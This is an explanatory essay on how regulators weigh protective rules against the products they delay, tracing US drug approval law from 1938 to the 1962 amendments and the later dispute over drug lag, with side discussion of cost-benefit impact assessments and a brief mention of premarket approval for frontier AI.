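# How regulators decided when protective rules may slow a valued technology: drugs, personal data, encryption and frontier AI

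## How governments weigh a protective rule against what it delays

Protective regulation limits what people may make, sell or send abroad, to prevent harm. When the restricted thing is also useful, the rule causes losses beyond the paperwork. Patients wait for a medicine, a service opens late or in another country, or an exporter loses a sale to a foreign rival. Governments have faced this trade-off repeatedly, and three long episodes left a good deal of evidence: the approval of new drugs in the United States, data protection law, mainly in Europe, and American controls on exporting encryption, the scrambling of data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Since 2021 lawmakers have had much the same argument about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

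The three older cases (drugs, personal data and encryption) are comparable because in each a government restricted a technology it also wanted, and each lasted long enough for people to measure some of the rule's effects. The rules also put the burden of proof on different parties, so comparing them can show whether a rule's form matters as much as its strictness.

### False approval and false refusal

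A regulator deciding whether a product may be sold can err by approving a harmful one (a false approval) or blocking a good one (a false refusal). Delaying a good product is also a false refusal for as long as the delay lasts. Much of the writing on drugs uses statistical terms, calling a false approval a type I error and a false refusal a type II error.

People harmed by a wrongly approved medicine are usually easier to identify than people harmed by a delay in approving a good one. An injured patient has a prescribing doctor and can talk to a journalist or a lawyer. Some injuries are also distinctive, such as the severe birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide. A person who dies while a good medicine awaits approval dies of the disease. The family may never have heard of the medicine and cannot know whether it would have worked for that patient. There may be many more of these deaths,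 but their number can only be estimated.

A think-tank post, NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, gives a pair of cases involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The FDA approved a swine flu vaccine in 1976, and 532 people developed paralysis from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder; 32 of them died. The other case is a delay of more than three years in approving misoprostol, a drug for gastric bleeding. Nobody can list the people who bled in the meantime and would otherwise not have. (Even the 532 is softer than it looks, since the syndrome also strikes people who have had no vaccine.)

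*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, adds that mistaken approvals tend to be corrected, because injuries to users provide evidence and the regulator can then withdraw the product. A refused product generates no such evidence because nobody is using it.

Officials notice that they get into more trouble for approving a harmful drug than for refusing a useful one. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that congressional committees investigated approvals but that he was "unable to find a single instance" of one investigating a refusal (quoted in a Townhall opinion column, 2014). Drug makers often keep quiet about refusals too. According to a Cato Institute article (2016), they hesitate to antagonise the agency or alarm their investors, so they mostly supply the extra data and wait.

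All of these writers want a less cautious FDA, and this influences which examples they choose. The asymmetry is still real, but it has exceptions. If a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks, its victims are as anonymous as those of any delay. The victims of a refusal can also be very visible when the product is already sold abroad. Townhall describes a mother in California who sent her son to England for a meningitis vaccine that the FDA had not yet approved.

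### Six kinds of rule, and what happens when nobody acts

The law strongly affects how often a regulator makes each error, mainly by setting who must supply the evidence (the burden of proof) and what happens if the regulator does nothing (the default).

| Form of rule | What the law requires | Who carries the burden of proof | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Whoever causes harm pays for it | The injured person, in court | The product stays on sale; victims can still sue |
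| Disclosure | The maker publishes certain facts | The government, which must show that the facts are false or missing | The product stays on sale |
| Notification | The maker tells the regulator about a product or activity | The government, which must find grounds to object | The maker goes ahead, sometimes after a waiting period |
| Licensing | A person or firm needs permission to do a kind of work | The applicant, who must show fitness | The applicant stays out of the trade |
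| Premarket approval | Each product needs a yes before sale | The maker, who must show safety and sometimes benefit | The product stays off the market |
| Export control | Listed goods need a licence to leave the country | The government chooses the list; the exporter must then justify the sale | The home market stays open; the export waits |

Real laws mix these forms, and the details vary. But the last column implies that a regulator with too few staff lets more through under disclosure or notification, and holds more up under licensing, premarket approval or export control. A budget cut therefore loosens the first kind of system and tightens the second, even though the law stays the same.

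Lawmakers can also set a deadline after which silence counts as approval. The United States government does this with its own regulations. Under the White House's *Executive Order #12866* (1993), an agency must send a significant draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the president's budget office, which normally has 90 days to review it. If the office has not returned the draft by then, the agency may publish it.

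Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard economic account of when to regulate a risk rather than rely on lawsuits. In Shavell's analysis, the choice depends on four factors: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would bring a suit, and what each system costs to run. He favoured liability for ordinary accidents and direct regulation for serious hazards to health or the environment.

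The point about ability to pay is the strongest of the four. A company worth $10 million has no more to lose from a $10 billion disaster than from a $10 million one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. But regulators often know less about a product than its maker does. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

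Premarket approval puts the heaviest demands on a maker who wants to sell domestically. *Certified Safe* (2024) urged governments to consider it for frontier AI.

### When a review is worth the wait

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument over delay. Suppose a regulator can spend a year reviewing each new product before sale. A good product saves 10,000 lives a year. A harmful one kills 50,000 people before someone takes it off the market. The review catches 80% of harmful products and never rejects a good one. Each product has probability *p* of being harmful.

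If the product is harmful, the review prevents 80% of 50,000 deaths, or 40,000 on average. If the product is good, the year of waiting costs 10,000 lives. The gain and the loss balance when

40,000 × *p* = 10,000 × (1 − *p*)

and that gives *p* = 0.2. The review pays only if the chance of harm is above 20%. At 5% it is a bad bargain: it saves 2,000 lives on average and costs 9,500.

If the delay is halved to six months, waiting leads to 5,000 deaths, the equation becomes 40,000 × *p* = 5,000 × (1 − *p*), and the break-even point falls to about 11%. Faster review is therefore justified for a wider range of products, which is a reason to hire more reviewers. This holds only if the faster reviewers are as good as the slow ones. If they catch 40% of harmful products instead of 80%, the break-even point returns to 20%. Disagreements about speeding up a regulator are very often about that catch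 rate.

The sum leaves out a lot, including irreversible harm. It caps the harm at 50,000 deaths because it assumes that someone can withdraw the product, but nobody can recall a secret once it is public, or software once strangers have copied it. If a harmful product would kill 5 million people, the one-year review is worthwhile at any chance of harm above about 0.25%.

It also assumes that somebody knows *p*. For a new pill, regulators can look at how earlier pills of the same type turned out. A technology without a track record has no such data, so two people with the same values can disagree about a rule because one guesses 5% and the other 30%. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, since that side loses if it cannot prove its case.

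Regulators and developers can also learn during a delay. Tests may show which patients should avoid a drug, or developers may find a safer design, and the better product makes up for part of the loss from waiting. Some dangers, though, appear only when very large numbers of people use a product, so a longer delay will not reveal them, but a limited release might. The calculation also starts with a finished product, so it leaves out products that firms never begin developing because they expect a year's delay.

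### The documents, and how far to trust them

Two kinds of official document show how governments weighed a rule's protection against what it would delay, or avoided doing so. A legislative record consists of the bills, hearings, committee reports, amendments and votes behind a law. It shows who asked for what and how the wording changed. An impact assessment is an official forecast of a proposed rule's costs and benefits, compared with those of other options.

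American presidents began to ask for such forecasts in the 1970s. In 1974, Gerald Ford ordered agencies to write an "inflation impact statement" for each major action, which *White House Orders, Bulletins, and Memoranda on Regulation* describes as a loose form of cost-benefit analysis. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 was much stricter. It required agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs, and to put numbers on both for any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that in 1981 agencies withdrew 95 regulations or had them sent back by the president's budget office.

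Bill Clinton replaced that order with a new one in 1993. It set a softer test, requiring that benefits "justify" costs, and allowed officials to count effects they could not price. Officials also had to consider alternatives, including not regulating or only giving the public better information.

The order binds executive agencies, so it does not cover laws that Congress writes itself. It also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, though not rules on exporting "non-defense" goods. If officials class a product as a weapon, agencies may therefore not have to estimate the cost of controlling it.

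Clinton's order is still in force, but *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes how orders from 2025 have undermined it. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one and show that the savings exceed the new rule's costs, a comparison that leaves out benefits. When the Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on gas-turbine emissions in January 2026, it gave dollar figures for the effects on business but not for those on health. The requirement itself is still disputed. In November 2026 the tax specialists Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant argued for exempting tax and transfer rules, in an essay excerpted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026).

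The European Union adopted impact assessment later. In its *Communication from the Commission on Impact Assessment* (2002), the European Commission, the EU's executive, said it would assess its major proposals, phasing in the practice from 2003. Officials would make a short preliminary assessment of each proposal and a longer one of those with large effects. The Commission called impact assessment "an aid to decision-making, not a substitute for political judgement".

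Both kinds of document need careful handling, partly because interested parties supply much of their content. Officials mostly don't know what a rule would cost companies, so they ask them. A firm that dislikes a rule has reason to quote a high cost, and campaigners for the rule have reason to quote a high figure for the harm. Witnesses at hearings are usually there because they want something. Some sides also take part in greater numbers than others. When the European Commission invited comments on its own rule-making procedures before a reform in April 2026, it received 288 submissions. The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) records that 100 came from business associations, 22 from companies and four from consumer organisations.

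An assessment may also cover a different text from the one that becomes law. The Commission assesses its own draft, and then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, rewrite it. According to the European Commission, Parliament has stopped assessing its amendments and the Council has never assessed its own. The assessment for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, covers the Commission's proposal rather than the final law. The legislative record does not always explain the changes, because negotiators settle the final text in closed meetings. The European Court of Auditors' *Law-making in the European Union after almost 20 years of Better Regulation* (2020) noted that the institutions did not regularly publish the working papers that show how negotiators reached each compromise.

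Governments sometimes skip the assessment. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) examined three sets of proposals that the Commission had called urgent and put forward without the usual assessment. The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on one of them. The Ombudsman found maladministration. The April 2026 reform of the Better Regulation rules nevertheless lists "political context" among the grounds for urgency. In Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno objected that the new rules turn the practice into a template.

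Governments also seldom check their forecasts. The European Court of Auditors reported that only a quarter of the Commission's assessments fully quantified costs and benefits, and that fewer than a third drew on a sound evaluation of earlier policy. Laws often provide for a later review but not for collecting the data it would need. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* found that 32 of 34 sampled EU laws from 2014 to 2016 had a review clause, but nine did not require member states to monitor the results.

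Where researchers have checked forecasts of regulatory costs against the results, the forecasts look poor, though not useless. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predicted with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The prediction was too high for 12 and too low for six. Costs were often lower than predicted because the rule had cut pollution by less than planned, which would have reduced the benefits too, so the overestimates do not mean the rules were better value than expected. The study also counted only direct costs, so it does not show how well anyone predicts the products that a rule delays or prevents.

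## Drug approval from 1938 to 1962

American law now bars the sale of a new medicine until the FDA has judged evidence that it is safe and effective. This rule developed through three statutes over 56 years. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act dealt mainly with adulteration and false labels. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Drug Amendments of 1962 added proof of effectiveness, and companies could no longer start selling a new drug just because the agency had not acted on their application.

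| Law | What the maker had to show before sale | How the government could stop a drug | If the government did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | Seize it, or prosecute the maker, once it was on sale | The drug stayed on sale |
| 1938 | Safety | Object within 60 days, or 180 with an extension | The drug went on sale |
| 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | Withhold approval | The drug stayed off the market |

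### From labels to safety

Courts narrowed even the ban on false labels, according to *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), a book by the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna that is critical of the later laws. In 1911 the Supreme Court agreed with a Kansas City seller of patent medicine that the ban did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning curative claims that were both false and fraudulent. The government then prosecuted the maker of a liniment advertised as a cure for tuberculosis, but lost in 1922 because a maker who believed in the liniment had no intent to defraud. Officials therefore had to prove intent to defraud as well as a false claim.

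A stronger bill reached Congress in 1933 but stalled for five years, according to the FDA's own history, *Part II*. Then Massengill, a Tennessee company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. The company flavoured the mixture with raspberry, and its laboratory checked the appearance, taste and fragrance. By September 1937 Massengill had shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

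Selling an untested medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the bottles only because they were labelled "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol, and this one had none. The Scientist credits the seizures with saving as many as 4,000 lives. Franklin Roosevelt signed the new Act on 25 June 1938.

### Sixty days to object

The 1938 law applied to any "new drug", which the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for its intended use. The maker filed an application containing its safety tests. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA blocked it or extended the period, to 180 days at most. To refuse an application, the FDA had to give the company notice and hold a hearing, and the company could then go to court. The agency could later suspend an application if the drug proved unsafe, but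 not if it proved ineffective, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware explained in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

This was notification with a waiting period, though it required more documentation than most notifications do. The maker had to supply the evidence, but the FDA had to review it before the waiting period ended. Estes Kefauver, the Tennessee senator behind the 1962 law, told colleagues that some harmful drugs had reached patients because the agency "simply did not have time to consider them". His speech in the Congressional Record (1962) refers to a list of drugs that companies had to withdraw after the FDA had cleared them. Some had caused cataracts, blood disorders or kidney disease, and some had killed people.

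Certain antibiotics already faced stricter rules. The government tested each batch, and the drugs had to meet a standard of efficacy as well as safety, according to the court opinion in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* (OpenJurist). But the rules covered only five named antibiotics and their derivatives, so they did not apply to newer ones.

### An inquiry that began with prices

Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, set out to address drug prices, not to change the test for new drugs. Prices were already a grievance. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission had published a study of how companies made and priced antibiotics, which *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes as a forerunner of Kefauver's hearings. Those hearings opened on 7 December 1959. Kefauver complained that with prescription drugs "he who orders does not buy and he who buys does not order",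 meaning that the doctor chose the brand and the patient had to pay whatever it cost.

The inquiry lasted about two years and uncovered much besides prices. Some companies left addiction out of their advertisements, and others told doctors that a drug had no side effects when it did. Henry Welch, head of the FDA's antibiotics section, resigned after the subcommittee found that he had received some $280,000 through a magazine he half owned, from article reprints bought by companies he was supposed to regulate. Kefauver estimated that about half of that went on printing.

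In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill, S. 1552, that combined new powers for the FDA with an attack on drug patents. The hearings on it filled another seven volumes. Government witnesses backed the FDA provisions. Abraham Ribicoff, whose department included the FDA, pointed out that makers of animal drugs, but not of human drugs, had been required to show effectiveness since 1913. Neither he nor the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, would take an official position on patents.

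### What opponents said proof would do

Drug companies first told the subcommittee that nothing needed to change. By the time they testified on the bill, they accepted about three-quarters of it, by Kefauver's count, but they still warned about delay. Eugene Beesley, chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, told a House committee that regulation should not "hamstring" the industry's medical advances, and that "disease and death can result from unnecessary delay" in releasing a lifesaving drug. Theodore Klumpp, a board member of the association and a former FDA medical director, feared recasting the American system in "a sterile, foreign mold". Both men's quotations come from Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes*, a campaign's collection of business warnings chosen to look foolish in hindsight. Beesley was making the argument about false refusals, and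 he was right that delay could cause deaths, but he could not say how many good drugs a test of effectiveness would delay, or for how long.

The American Medical Association (AMA) went further than the companies and told the subcommittee that it could support nothing in the bill. Its position was awkward because for decades it had evaluated drugs' effectiveness itself. A council of experts reviewed drugs, and only those with its Seal of Acceptance could advertise in the association's journals. The AMA dropped the seal in 1955. Kefauver charged that it did so for the advertising revenue; Wardell and Lasagna think the growing workload and cost mattered too.

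The doctors' objection was about who should decide. Wardell and Lasagna later made the same objection, arguing that finding the right drug for a patient often takes trial and error, and that a drug that does worse than its rivals on average may still be the best one for some people. If a national committee keeps that drug off the market, they argued, those people lose it and their doctors never find out that it would have worked best for them.

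That is a good argument for having several drugs to choose from, but a weaker one for letting doctors judge whether a drug works at all. The evidence is in the same book. Wardell and Lasagna had compared two forms of the painkiller methadone in 100 patients. They had less than a 10% chance of detecting a real 20% difference between the two, and would have needed 4,500 patients to raise that chance to 95%. Telling a drug from no drug is usually easier. But if a planned trial with 100 patients can miss a difference of this size, a family doctor with a dozen patients and no comparison group will miss it most of the time. Kefauver worried that such a doctor, relying on the maker's claims, would prescribe a nearly inert product instead of an older one that worked.

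In March 1962 the subcommittee approved the bill five to three, along party lines. It then went to the full Judiciary Committee, where its patent sections did badly.

### Thalidomide

A West German company introduced thalidomide in 1957. Doctors in 46 countries prescribed it to women who were pregnant or soon would be, often for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities as a result. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The 60-day rule made it hard to refuse the application, so Kelsey had to keep finding it incomplete and asking for more data. Each resubmission restarted the 60 days.

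Her story reached the newspapers in July 1962, the same week the Judiciary Committee sent a weakened bill to the Senate. On 3 August John F. Kennedy sent the committee amendments that he called "essential" in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962). The committee reopened the bill and on 20 August voted unanimously to strengthen it. It explained the changes the next day in the second part of its report, *Drug Industry act of 1962* (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, 1962). On 4 October the House passed the final text by 347 votes to none (Voteview, *87th Congress > House > Vote 226*). The Senate was also unanimous, and Kennedy signed the law on 10 October.

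The introduction to an FDA oral history of Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who drafted drug bills, states that Congress would probably have passed no new drug law without thalidomide. Wardell and Lasagna agree, but they count this against the law. They point out that Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old rules and that the new requirements would not have prevented such a disaster.

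They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but they are less convincing about the rest of the law. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) allowed the FDA to demand animal tests before anyone gave an experimental drug to people, and Kefauver believed that tests on rabbits would have revealed the deformities. Investigators now had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this unfeasible or contrary to the patient's interests. The health secretary could suspend a dangerous drug at once and hold the hearing afterwards. New drugs also now needed the FDA's approval, so a reviewer like Kelsey no longer had to object before a deadline to keep one off the market.

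### The price of agreement

Under the 1962 law, nobody may sell a new drug until the government has approved it. Within 180 days of an application, the health secretary, in practice the FDA, must either approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. The company has 30 days to accept, and the hearing must start within another 90 days. A decision must follow within 90 days of the final briefs.

James Eastland, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, presented the 180-day deadline as a protection for innovation that would help prevent "bureaucratic inertia" from keeping useful drugs from patients. But the law set no penalty for missing the deadline, and Eastland cited the agency's shortage of staff as a reason for giving it more time. From then on, that shortage would delay drugs instead of allowing them onto the market.

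Congress made a more deliberate concession in the wording of the effectiveness test. The FDA must refuse a drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it does what its label claims. Congress had considered requiring a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the case for the drug outweighed the case against it. Eastland told the Senate that the committee asked for less because responsible clinicians could disagree and the majority of "so-called experts" had "often been wrong in initially condemning a new drug".

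If good trials persuaded only three out of ten qualified experts that a drug works, the FDA would probably have to refuse it under a preponderance test. Under the test Congress adopted, the FDA can approve it, provided the three reached their conclusion "fairly and responsibly". The Fourth Circuit read the law this way in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), holding that "substantial" meant the support of "a responsible body of qualified opinion" rather than of most experts.

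The same clause required the evidence to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in patients, by qualified experts. A controlled study compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not, so letters from satisfied doctors were no longer enough. FDA regulations that Wardell and Lasagna reprint ruled out uncontrolled studies as the sole basis for approval. The regulations allowed researchers to use past patients for comparison where a disease took a predictable course, as acute leukaemia in children then did. Congress had softened the standard to protect unpopular drugs, but its requirements for method were demanding, and they account for most of the later cost of proving effectiveness.

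Congress also shifted the burden of proof for drugs already on sale. The FDA could now withdraw a drug without showing that it was dangerous if, in light of new evidence, the drug was "not shown to be safe" or there was no substantial evidence that it worked.

Kefauver's patent provisions were the largest sacrifice. He had wanted compulsory licensing, under which a patent holder must let competitors make the drug for a fee. He had also wanted a stricter test for patents on modified drugs and a duty to file patent agreements with the government. The committee removed all three. It accepted testimony that compulsory licensing would "seriously reduce the incentives" to take the risks of research. Kefauver then proposed a narrower version, which the final law also left out. It would have allowed licences only after three years, at a royalty of 8%, and only for drugs that sold to druggists at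 more than five times the cost of production and research.

Senator Estes Kefauver conceded that the bill did nothing to lower the price of patented drugs, which had been his original aim. It still required a drug's common name to appear in letters at least half as large as the brand name. He hoped that this would help doctors order cheaper versions of unpatented drugs, which hospitals sometimes bought for a half or a third of the brand's price. Time (1962) reported that few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had just enacted.

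### Checking the drugs already on sale

The new test also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938. After a two-year grace period, the agency could withdraw any that lacked substantial evidence for their claims. Drugs that had never gone through the 1938 procedure were exempt as long as their makers added no new claims.

The FDA did not have the staff to re-examine the 3,000 to 4,000 drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, so in 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate them. The FDA ordered each company to send in the best data it had. Panels of specialists then rated more than 16,000 claims on the drugs' labels, on a scale from "effective" through "probably" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". The panels' final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), called the quality of the evidence poor,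 and its findings applied to more than 80% of the drugs then on the market, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21*.

Acting on the ratings took much longer than making them. Mintz (1969) reported that Upjohn sued when the FDA moved against Panalba, an antibiotic combination that was one of the company's most popular products. The FDA won, but other manufacturers continued to challenge it, and one case reached the Supreme Court in 1973. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided.

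So about 32% of the products it had ruled on failed. This is an unusually direct measure of false approval, because regulators seldom apply a new test to everything that passed the old one. However, "not effective" meant that nobody had produced good enough evidence for the claims, and some of these drugs may have helped some patients. A review of approved drugs also cannot count the good ones that a stricter test would have delayed. The review also used up research effort. Wardell and Lasagna reported an industry complaint that companies were diverting resources from new medicines to defending old ones.

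## The dispute over drug delay, 1962 to 1992

The FDA's review of older medicines produced a count of false approvals. False refusals are much harder to count, because researchers first have to work out which drugs Americans would have had under a different law. Two researchers who tried to do this published their work in 1973. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, and the economist Sam Peltzman compared it with a forecast of what would have happened had Congress kept the 1938 rules. Both came to think that the 1962 law had done Americans more harm than good.

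### What British patients could get

Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics called this gap the drug lag, a term that also covers drugs that reached the United States later than Britain. Britain was a useful comparison because its rules differed on the point in dispute, proof of effectiveness. A British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs from 1963, but companies did not have to prove that the drugs worked until 1971.

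To judge whether the missing drugs were any good, Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered many of the drugs important. Doctors at a leading American teaching hospital had not heard of many of them, but generally wanted the ones they knew. British patients suffered more side effects from new drugs because they took more of them, but Wardell judged this harm small compared with the harm older drugs were already causing.

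The gap was especially wide for heart and blood-pressure drugs. From 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new medicine for high blood pressure, according to the Cato Institute, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that FDA staff blamed one official, who distrusted anything a drug company told him and thought there were enough drugs already ("Both are sound attitudes, but he carried them to extremes"). If they were right, some of the lag came from one person's power to block an application, and Congress could have removed that power and still kept its test of effectiveness.

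Practolol, a beta-blocker used to treat heart disease, shows how hard it is to estimate the harm from delaying a drug. Some patients with asthma or heart failure could tolerate it but not propranolol, the beta-blocker available in the United States. Wardell later estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay by critics of the agency. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. In 1981, the FDA approved a different beta-blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. Some Americans probably died because of the wait for a drug of this kind, but if the FDA had approved practolol as Britain did, others would have suffered eye damage.

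The same essay cites a comparison in which about 3% of approved drugs in the United States and Spain, and 4% in Britain, came off the market for safety reasons. These similar rates are weak support for the idea that American caution made drugs much safer, although withdrawals reflect only the harms that somebody noticed.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

Wardell could only compare drugs that existed somewhere, but Peltzman's study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), also covered drugs that companies had never developed. Peltzman used data for 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model that predicted how many new drugs would appear each year. The most important of its three variables was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, on the theory that companies spend more on research when sales are good. He then used the model to forecast the years after 1962 and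 compared the forecasts with the number of new drugs that appeared.

| Average per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compounds | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new products | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

A "new compound" here is one that nobody had sold before. The other products were mostly new mixtures of old drugs, or old drugs under new brand names. For the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new compounds a year, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

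Peltzman measured the loss in consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. If a patient would have paid $10 for a drug that costs $4, the patient gains $6, which is lost if the drug never arrives. He put the yearly loss from missing drugs at $300–400 million, and added $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost more. He then subtracted a gain of under $100 million, the money no longer wasted on drugs that did not work. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, or about 6% of all drug sales.

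The figure for waste is small because Peltzman thought few of the new compounds had been useless. He reasoned that if false claims had misled doctors, sales of the bad drugs should have fallen as doctors learned that they didn't work, and he saw little sign of this. Ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association also put ineffective drugs at under 10% of new compounds, both before and after 1962. The FDA's review failed about a third of the products it ruled on, but it also covered mixtures and rebranded drugs, and it failed products for lack of proof as well as for not working.

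Three other economists, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, criticized the reasoning about sales. They pointed out that without an official check, some doctors might be wary of a new drug and prescribe it too little at first. Its sales would then rise as doctors gained confidence, which could hide the decline in sales expected of an ineffective drug.

An earlier cost-benefit study, James Jondrow's 1972 doctoral thesis, had reached the opposite conclusion, that the law was clearly good for consumers. Jondrow and Peltzman found similar rates of ineffective drug use. In *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, Grabowski attributed most of their disagreement to the fact that Jondrow assigned no value to the drugs that never appeared. The verdict on the law therefore depended on whether those 25 drugs a year would have existed without it, and whether they would have been worth having.

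### "Name one"

Peltzman's findings reached the public through a Newsweek column by the economist Milton Friedman. Senator Gaylord Nelson responded by holding five days of hearings in February and March 1973, which his staff saw as a chance to refute the critics. Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned practolol and a similar drug, but said that he was no pharmacologist and that his case rested just as much on drugs nobody had developed. Nelson replied that Peltzman therefore had "no case at all".

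The test was unfair, since nobody can name a medicine that was never invented. But for the same reason, Peltzman could not support his estimate with examples, and its accuracy depended on his forecast.

The FDA's defence had a similar flaw. Henry Simmons, who ran its Bureau of Drugs, testified that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans lacked an alternative. Seidman points out that this claim is nearly circular, because the FDA would not regard a drug as known to be safe and effective until it had seen enough evidence to approve it.

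Some of the law's defenders worried instead that doctors prescribed badly. A congressional aide described a new drug to Seidman as "another killer drug in the hands of doctors who will misuse it". Someone who believes this will not accept high sales as evidence that a drug is good, and Peltzman's whole method relied on sales. But bad prescribing is an odd argument for the 1962 law, which did little to control how doctors used a drug once it was on the market.

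Wardell's lists of named drugs were harder to dismiss. In September 1974 Richard Crout, by then head of the Bureau of Drugs, appeared with Wardell before two Senate subcommittees and took back the FDA's earlier statements on the drug lag. Wardell said in turn that the agency had improved a great deal.

### Other explanations for the fall

The FDA also argued that innovation had started to decline before 1962. Peltzman's averages for new compounds show no such decline, though averaging obscures a peak of more than 50 a year at the end of the 1950s. The number of mixtures and rebranded drugs introduced did fall before 1962, from 352 a year to 239. Peltzman replied that his model already allowed for changes in demand.

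The FDA said that the drugs that had disappeared were mostly trivial and that important new ones were arriving as steadily as ever. But it kept changing its judgment of which drugs were important. Grabowski compared four of its lists and found that, for 1959, the 1971 list had 21 important drugs and the 1974 list had four. Sales suggest that the loss was real. Compounds introduced in 1957–1961 took 20% of the prescription market, and those introduced in 1967–1971 took 5.5%, a fall about as steep as that in the number of new compounds. Sales are a poor guide to the importance of drugs for rare diseases, but that was also true before 1962.

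Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's head, argued more persuasively that new drugs were also becoming scarcer in England, France and West Germany, so perhaps researchers everywhere had used up the easy discoveries. Others blamed thalidomide itself for making companies and doctors more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that fewer adventurous drugs would have gone into testing even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Safety tests were also becoming more elaborate, and companies might have adopted them to protect their reputations even if regulators had not required them.

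Peltzman's model could not separate any of this from the effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to do so in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), using Britain as a control. Scientific knowledge crosses borders, and thalidomide had injured far more people in Britain than in America, so worldwide causes should have affected British research at least as much as American research. They measured how many new compounds each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market at home per dollar of research spending, allowing five years between the spending and the drug.

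| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–1966 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–1970 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–1974 | 74 | 42 |

*New compounds per dollar of research, with each country's 1966–1970 level set at 100.*

By the late 1960s, the number of drugs produced per research dollar had fallen to about a sixth of its level at the start of the decade in the United States, and to about a third in Britain. So part of the decline had a worldwide cause, and the United States had an additional cause of its own.

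For a more careful estimate, they assumed that without the law American productivity would have fallen after 1960 at the British rate of 15% a year, and they attributed only the additional decline to the law. In one version, the law lowered the natural logarithm of productivity by 0.85, which multiplied the research cost of a new drug by about 2.3 (e^0.85). In another version, which used the FDA's review times to measure strictness, the multiple was about 1.8. The law accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

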